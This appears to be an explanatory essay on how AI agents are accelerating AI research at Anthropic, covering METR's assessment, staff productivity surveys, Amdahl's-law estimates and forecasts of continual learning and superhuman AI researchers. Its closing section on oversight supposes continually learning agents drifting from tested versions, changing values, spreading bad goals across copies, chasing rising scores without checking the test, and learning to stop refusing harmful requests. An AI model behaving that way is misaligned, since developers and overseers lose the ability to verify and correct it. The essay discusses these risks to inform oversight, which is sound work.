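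Anthropic also gave Claude agents the open-ended research problem of getting a weak model to supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% over a combined 800 hours, for about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

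### What staff say agents lack

Anthropic describes the remaining gap mainly as one of judgment. The company's April system card for Claude Mythos Preview described the speedup as being in "engineering execution rather than research judgment," as quoted by Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view. One employee thought people were better at seeing beyond the immediate task to the bigger picture.

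Such comments don't separate judgment from project context. If an agent trusts the February scores in the running example because it has no record of the change to the test, a colleague could easily conclude that the agent has poor taste.

One of Anthropic's tests comes closer to separating the two. The company found 129 points in real research sessions where the researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion was rated better 51% of the time, and that of Mythos Preview, which came about five months later, was rated better 64% of the time.

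Both models saw the same record, so the improvement must have come from making better use of it. That suggests training before release can close part of the gap. But Anthropic chose moments when people had gone wrong, so the 64% doesn't mean Claude usually chooses better than a researcher. The test also can't show how much better the models would have done with what the researchers remembered from earlier sessions.

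### Asking staff how much AI helps

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have been doing anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Tom's Hardware pointed out that the company's figures were unaudited and came out days after Anthropic filed to go public.

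*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, explains what a 4x gain would literally mean. Anthropic would have to be indifferent between its current situation and one where its technical staff had no AI but did everything, including thinking and holding meetings, four times as fast. Redwood considered it very unlikely that AI was helping that much.

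METR tried to get better answers by asking about value as well as speed. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build a chart in one hour instead of ten, but she wouldn't have built it otherwise and it is worth only an hour of her time. She has worked ten times as fast without creating extra value. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 87 software engineers. It asked them how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The median answers to three such questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, compared with 3 times for speed.

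Even the answers about value may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew that developers had overestimated AI's benefits in its earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may not be typical.

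Small samples make such surveys even less reliable. According to METR, the surveys in Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents, so one person's answer could change a percentage by more than five points. METR also criticized the staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR objected to the survey's sample size, wording and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR still agreed with the report's conclusion, based on other evidence.

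### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR then tried to measure Anthropic's progress more directly. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks at the company, from mid-August to late October 2026, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. The team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

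| Estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment, for well-specified tasks | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Main analysis of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analyzing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that the METR team was not unanimous. The confidence interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score, and most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also have made the later progress look unusually fast. The lower figure for all developers might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

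METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. By that 80% estimate, Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's contribution. Staff disagreed about the cause, and one named hiring as probably the biggest factor.

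Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other developers move faster. METR took no payment, but it acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies.

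*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI means recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI). Readers therefore can't tell how METR weighed the time people spend supplying context, or whether its finding is evidence against missing context as a barrier.

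Anthropic's own estimates had been rising too. In April it estimated that the speedup from AI was well short of a doubling. Benzinga (2026) reported that by August the company thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, and was less confident in that assessment than before. Brinsa describes a private version of the August report that put the central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

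The assessment is good evidence that agents can greatly speed up research while people still supply some of the context. It doesn't refute the argument for continual learning, which is about replacing researchers. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though staff saw "signs of life". A lack of continual learning would explain this limitation, but so would the simpler possibility that the models' judgment is still too weak.

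The forum post *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* recommends pairing people with AI, so that each supplies what the other lacks and researchers get results sooner. The success of such pairings is only indirect evidence about whether agents could run a project alone.

### The share of work left to people

Even very fast agents can't speed a project up much if people still have to do a large part of it. Suppose people must do a share h of the work at their old speed, and agents do the rest s times faster. The project speeds up by a factor of

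1/(h + (1 − h)/s)

Computer scientists use the same formula, called Amdahl's law, for programs that can run only partly in parallel. If the people's part takes a fifth of the original time (h = 0.2) and agents do the rest 10 times as fast (s = 10), the project goes about 3.6 times as fast. However fast the agents become, the project can never go more than 5 times as fast, because the people's part still takes as long as before.

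| Share left to people (h) | Agents 10 times as fast | Agents 100 times as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

When the people's share, h, is 20%, making the agents another ten times faster raises the speedup only from 3.6 to 4.8. Halving h instead raises it from 3.6 to 5.3.

Suppose the six-month project in the running example originally took 125 working days. The researcher still does 25 days of work, but agents finish the other 100 days' worth in 10. The project now takes 35 days, and her share of the time rises from 20% to 71%.

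The formula leaves out the time spent briefing the agents, which she didn't need to do when she did everything herself. If she spends another 10 days explaining what she has tried and why, the project takes 45 days and the speedup falls to 2.8. Agents that remembered the project would save those 10 days. They would save more if their memory also let them take over half of her original 25 days of work, for example by judging which results to trust. The project would then take about 24 days, a speedup of 5.3. These numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that better memory would help most if it let agents take over decisions as well as spare people from repeating themselves.

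Some delays affect a project the same way as h. If a training run takes a week, a faster or better-informed agent will not finish it sooner.

### Whether the share is shrinking

Nobody has published a direct measurement of h. But since the speedup can't exceed 1/h, any estimate of the speedup puts an upper limit on h.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working to double the pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Progress comes from both better software and more training compute, so software would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace on its own. Software progress depends on researchers' labor and on compute for experiments. If these matter equally and compute grows no faster than before,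 the rate of software progress rises with the square root of labor, so making it two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labor. New ideas also become harder to find, and Cotra's final guess is about ten times the labor.

| Estimate | Researchers' speedup | Largest possible h |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa's estimate from code output (July 2026) | 2.5 | 40% |
| Poll of 130 Anthropic employees (March 2026) | 4 | 25% |
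| Cotra's estimate from METR's assessment (November 2026) | 10 | 10% |
| Informal polls at Anthropic (October 2026) | 12 | 8% |

These estimates measure different things, so the table can't show a trend. The informal polls, in which staff voted with emoji reactions on Slack, are especially weak evidence. Cotra's figure depends heavily on its assumptions. Kwa calculates that, with weights Greenblatt has proposed for labor and compute, doubling the pace of research takes a speedup of only about 3.5, which would allow an h of up to 28%. If AI helps people with their own part of the work, h could exceed all of these limits.

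Kwa's estimate starts from Anthropic's report that each contributor was merging eight times as much code as before 2025. He assumes coding used to take half a researcher's time. If the other half were a strict bottleneck, as in the formula above, useful code output could never more than double. So either much of the new code adds little, or extra code can partly replace other kinds of work, as Kwa's basic model assumes. In that model, because coding was only half the job, eight times as much code makes researchers about 2.8 times as productive (the square root of 8). The figure drops to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, and Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. The true figure could be below 2 if AI-written code is much wordier, or if people use AI to write a lot of barely useful code.

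Extra code can replace other work, for example by letting researchers try more ideas. Brinsa reports that a researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. In the running example, if the tests took few resources, agents could test all three remaining ideas, and nobody would need the researcher's hunch about which one is a dead end.

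Anthropic's data on agents' work suggest that h is falling. In May 2026 Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks, up from 26% six months earlier. Over the past year, staff have also corrected Claude or taken over from it less and less often. However, another copy of Claude judged whether the tasks had succeeded, mainly by whether the user had needed to correct the agent. Staff might also be correcting agents less often because they no longer follow the work closely enough to notice mistakes.

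The share of work that agents do is also hard to define. One reason, raised in a comment on Redwood Research's blog, is that AI changes what work a company does. If agents run a hundred experiments that nobody would otherwise have run, their share of the work rises, but the researcher still has as many decisions to make. Some of h may also be a matter of choice, since a laboratory may want people to set its goals and approve its releases no matter how much its agents remember.

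### Whether people lose the context

People built much of their project context by doing the work that agents now do. The researcher learned how noisy her test was by repeating runs herself. If an agent had repeated them and reported only the average, she might never have learned to distrust a half-point gap. Naur's account of programming implies a similar risk, because he thought programmers come to understand a program by building it.

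Some of Anthropic's staff describe a similar loss of context. One wrote that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Another missed the small favors colleagues used to ask, such as help getting a script to run, which had created "a little mutual awareness". The Glasgow physicists learned to measure sapphire through this kind of contact, and the inventors who lost a longtime partner may have lost knowledge they had gained in the same way. But the staff comments are few, anonymous and selected by the company for publication, so they can't show how common the problem is.

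Review doesn't fully solve this problem. Anthropic expects that human review will slow AI development if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it. Kwa notes that if agents become fast enough, researchers may not have time to read any of the code. In the earlier calculation, spending 10 extra days catching up on what the agents had done would add as much time to the project as the 10 days of briefing. If the researcher skipped the catching up, the project would finish sooner, but she would have less information for judging the results.

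The current speedup may therefore depend partly on knowledge people gained before they delegated so much. Anyone who worked on Anthropic's code before February 2025 learned it when people still wrote nearly all of it. Someone who joined in late 2026 may never have that experience. If the experience matters, newer staff will be worse at briefing agents and catching their mistakes, even with the same general ability.

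Losing the details may also do little harm. Laboratory heads have never needed to know every setting in every script, and researchers who delegate have time to follow more projects. Agents can explain their code on request, and their logs may be more complete than a researcher's memory. A company could test how much of their feel for the work researchers lose by delegating. It could ask them to predict the results of the next experiments on projects they had delegated and on projects they had worked on by hand. If they predicted equally well on both, the loss would probably be small.

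## Forecasts of what better continual learning would change

Some forecasters consider continual learning the main ability AI still lacks, while others forecast when AI will take over AI research without treating it as a separate step. This difference helps explain why forecasts range from 2027 to the 2030s.

### Forecasts that wait for continual learning

In June 2025 Patel guessed that AI would learn on the job as well as people do by around 2032. That December he thought human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years, until about 2030 to 2035. He expected it to arrive gradually, just as in-context learning has improved gradually since GPT-3. He thought a company would probably release an early version in 2026, and that its rivals would soon work out and copy the method, so nobody would gain a runaway lead.

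*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay from early 2026, argues that the wait may be shorter. An overhang means that most of the necessary parts already exist and only a connection between them is missing. A model's weights hold more facts than anyone could learn in several lifetimes, and its context window holds hundreds of pages, but nothing transfers what the model learns in the window into its weights. The essay compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which people keep old memories but can't form new ones.

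The essay's main evidence is two designs from Google, Hope and an earlier one called Titans. Titans has a small memory network that adjusts its own weights when it reads surprising text. After fine-tuning, it was more than 90% accurate on questions that required combining facts scattered across a million tokens. But the largest Titans model had only 760 million parameters. Such models would also be expensive to run for many users, because each user or project would need its own weights, and providers save money by processing many requests with the same ones. A reader of the essay commented that training data is another obstacle, because models train mostly on finished books and documents, which seldom show someone failing, getting feedback and learning from it.

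### Forecasts with no separate step for it

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, described a three-stage forecasting model in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). In the model, AI first automates coding, then automates research taste, and then improves itself without human researchers. Research taste includes choosing experiments and learning from them, so the model covers some learning from experience, but it has no separate stage for learning on the job.

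Kokotajlo named continual learning as one of two especially plausible limits on current methods, along with the amount of data they need. He thought human-level continual learning might be only a few years away, but wouldn't have been surprised if AI had made only a small part of the progress needed. He also doubted that automating AI research required it, since agents might compensate with huge file systems, regular weight updates and quick training in new practice environments.

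The group's August forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), relies mainly on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. In its simplest version, the uplift after t months is

u(t) = 1 + (u₀ − 1) × 2^(t/d)

where u₀ is today's uplift and d is the number of months in which u − 1 doubles. Kokotajlo's estimates were an uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 at the point where a company would rather lose its human programmers than its coding agents. For u − 1 to grow from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028.

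Project context doesn't appear in this formula, but it could make the forecast wrong. If people had to keep doing a tenth of the original coding work because only they had the context, the uplift could never exceed 10, so the curve would flatten before it reached 20.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their group's dates forward in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They define this as AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Most of their methods give dates in 2027, though one gives mid-2028. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. This forecast conflicts most directly with Patel's, because such AI would have to learn the local details of every job or manage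 without them.

Their biggest reason was METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic. They calculate that AI alone has made the company's progress 1.7 times as fast. A similar calculation using the low end of METR's range gives about 1.2. METR measured this speedup while people were still supplying context. Extrapolating it therefore predicts when agents could replace researchers only if the work left to people also keeps shrinking.

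The table includes a simplified version of the group's model by Kwa, which METR's *Notes* describe as having only eight parameters.

| Forecaster | Made in | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | June 2025 | AI learns on the job as well as people do | Around 2032 |
| Patel | December 2025 | Human-level continual learning | About 2030 to 2035 |
| Kokotajlo | December 2025 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2031 |
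| Kwa | February 2026 | AI automates 99% of AI research and development | Around 2032 |
| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Even chance before 2029 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

### What 2026 has already tested

Patel was largely right about 2026. Companies released agents that review and correct their own notes, and Google published its sleep framework, but neither came close to human-level learning. The overhang essay's author expected techniques like those in Titans and Hope to reach leading models soon. So far, Google has published results for its sleep framework only on small models.

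Recent evidence weighs against the slower forecasts of automation. In December 2025 Kokotajlo thought benchmark progress would more likely than not slow within a year or two, but time horizons have since grown faster. By April he had moved his date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7 times in November. Because the model missed by so much in three months, it is also a weak basis for confidence in the mid-2028 date.

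Comparisons with the AI 2027 scenario have changed just as quickly. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and the August update raised this to 70–90%. In November the group described the AI-driven speedup as five months ahead of the scenario. But the earlier figures combined several measures, so the change doesn't mean that every measure overtook the scenario in three months.

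The year's events support Kokotajlo's view that AI research could speed up greatly without human-level continual learning. They have not disproved Patel's claim that AI can't do whole jobs without such learning, because no company has yet run its research without people.

### Whether faster research would feed on itself

A superhuman AI researcher would matter more if each improvement in AI sped up the next. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in human labor, computing power or other outside inputs. Their condition is

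r × e × c > 1

Here r is the return to research, or how much more efficient algorithms become for a given increase in research effort. More efficient algorithms need less computing power to reach the same capability. The second factor, e, is how much research effort rises with AI capability, and c is how much capability rises with efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues estimate r at about 1 and c at about 6.5, with capability measured in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. So e has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point has to increase research effort by more than about 15%.

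They don't think AI has reached that level. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Even if Anthropic's staff had become four times as productive over those 16 points, as the staff reported, the gain would average about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). However, the gain per point could have risen recently. If nearly all of the gain had come in the last 8 points, it would be about 19% per point over those 8. In a METR note with the same title as the paper, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

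Continual learning could raise e by reducing the share of the work left to people. In the earlier calculations, faster agents helped far more when people did 5% of the work rather than 20%.

AI might also get better at improving algorithms without getting better at learning in unfamiliar situations. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. But they suggest a narrow system might discover an efficient way to update a model's weights during use, which could quickly broaden the progress.

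### If continual learning makes no further progress

If models kept improving but agents still worked with fixed weights and notes no better than today's, project context would remain split between people and files. Facts would still spread as soon as one copy wrote them down, but agents would gain new skills only with the next model release, which took 60 to 150 days in the earlier example.

People's time would probably be the main limit. In the earlier example of a 125-day project, the researcher's own work and the briefing would still take 35 days, however fast the agents became.

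Better judgment could ease this limit even without better memory. The August update mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' research taste on tasks with checkable answers. An agent with good taste might not need the researcher's hunch about the dead end, but would still need to know that the test questions changed in March.

Agents could also run out of easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimizes an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples, and discusses the common view that agents only pick the low-hanging fruit. If the remaining improvements depend on project context, progress could slow even while agents do most of the work.

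### If progress is gradual

The evidence from 2026 fits this case best. Agents would probably first take over keeping track of facts, such as the failed orderings and the changed test, while the researcher would keep making the judgments she finds hard to explain. Lessons could spread through a laboratory within days if the laboratory updated shared notes and small trained modules every night. Patel expects diminishing returns from adding copies, because the first thousand agents in a job would each learn a lot, while the millionth would see little that the others had missed.

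As agents took over more of the project context, waiting for experiments would take up a larger share of each project's time. If 20 of the project's 125 days were spent waiting for training runs, and agents did all the other work ten times as fast, the project would take 30.5 days, about two thirds of it waiting. Agents that remembered earlier failures could save some of this time by running fewer useless experiments.

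Computing power might also run short. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 and final training runs used the other 10%. Agents need computing power too, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

### If there is a sudden advance

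If a company found a way for an agent to learn a project as quickly as a good new colleague and remember it for months, the agent could hold nearly all of the project's context. The company could also copy the agent along with its experience. The overhang essay compares the possible effect to that of reinforcement learning, which many people credit with shortening the doubling time of time horizons from about seven months to four or five.

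Lessons might spread within hours, but only if the company could combine what different copies had learned. Two copies that had worked on different projects would have different weights, and merging the weights could damage what each copy had learned. The company might have to keep the copies separate and have them share lessons in writing, as agents do now.

Computing power and slow experiments would still limit progress. Some new algorithms help only in larger training runs, so a laboratory would need more chips to benefit from them. New designs also take time to train, and the AI Futures Project lowered its estimate of the chance of very rapid progress when it took this into account. Poor judgment could limit progress too, since an agent could remember every failed experiment and still choose a bad experiment next.

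### What it would mean for oversight

Companies currently test a model and then release it with fixed weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes this as a benefit for now, because malicious users could easily make a model racist if it updated on everyone's feedback. The LessWrong sequence on continual learning warns that an agent that keeps learning may no longer match the version its developer tested. Testers might be unable to recreate months of experience, and repeating the tests during use could be too expensive. The agent could also learn dangerous material that the developer had deliberately left out of its training data.

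An agent's values could also change. Developers can choose training tasks that don't reward bad behavior, but they have less control over what an agent encounters during deployment. In the running example, an agent that learned only from rising scores might stop checking whether the test had changed. An agent might also reflect on conflicting goals and replace them with simpler principles that its developers never intended. The overhang essay adds that a model could learn to classify a harmful request differently and stop refusing it.

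Shared notes or weight updates could spread a bad lesson, or even a new goal, from one copy of a model to others. Weight updates shared by thousands of copies are the most dangerous because they are much harder to inspect than notes. The sequence therefore recommends keeping safety-critical changes in text where possible, though it concedes that agents limited to text might lose out to more capable ones.

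These are mostly predictions, because today's agents don't learn well enough for researchers to test the predictions properly. If Lifland and colleagues' forecast for 2027 is right, there may be little time left to test them. They argue that companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe, and they call for a pause or much slower development.

Continual learning could also make oversight easier. Readable memories would give people another way to see what an agent had learned and why it acted as it did. Developers could correct bad behavior sooner if feedback from use reached the model faster. An agent that remembered its past actions might report on them more accurately, although people would still need to check those reports against the logs.
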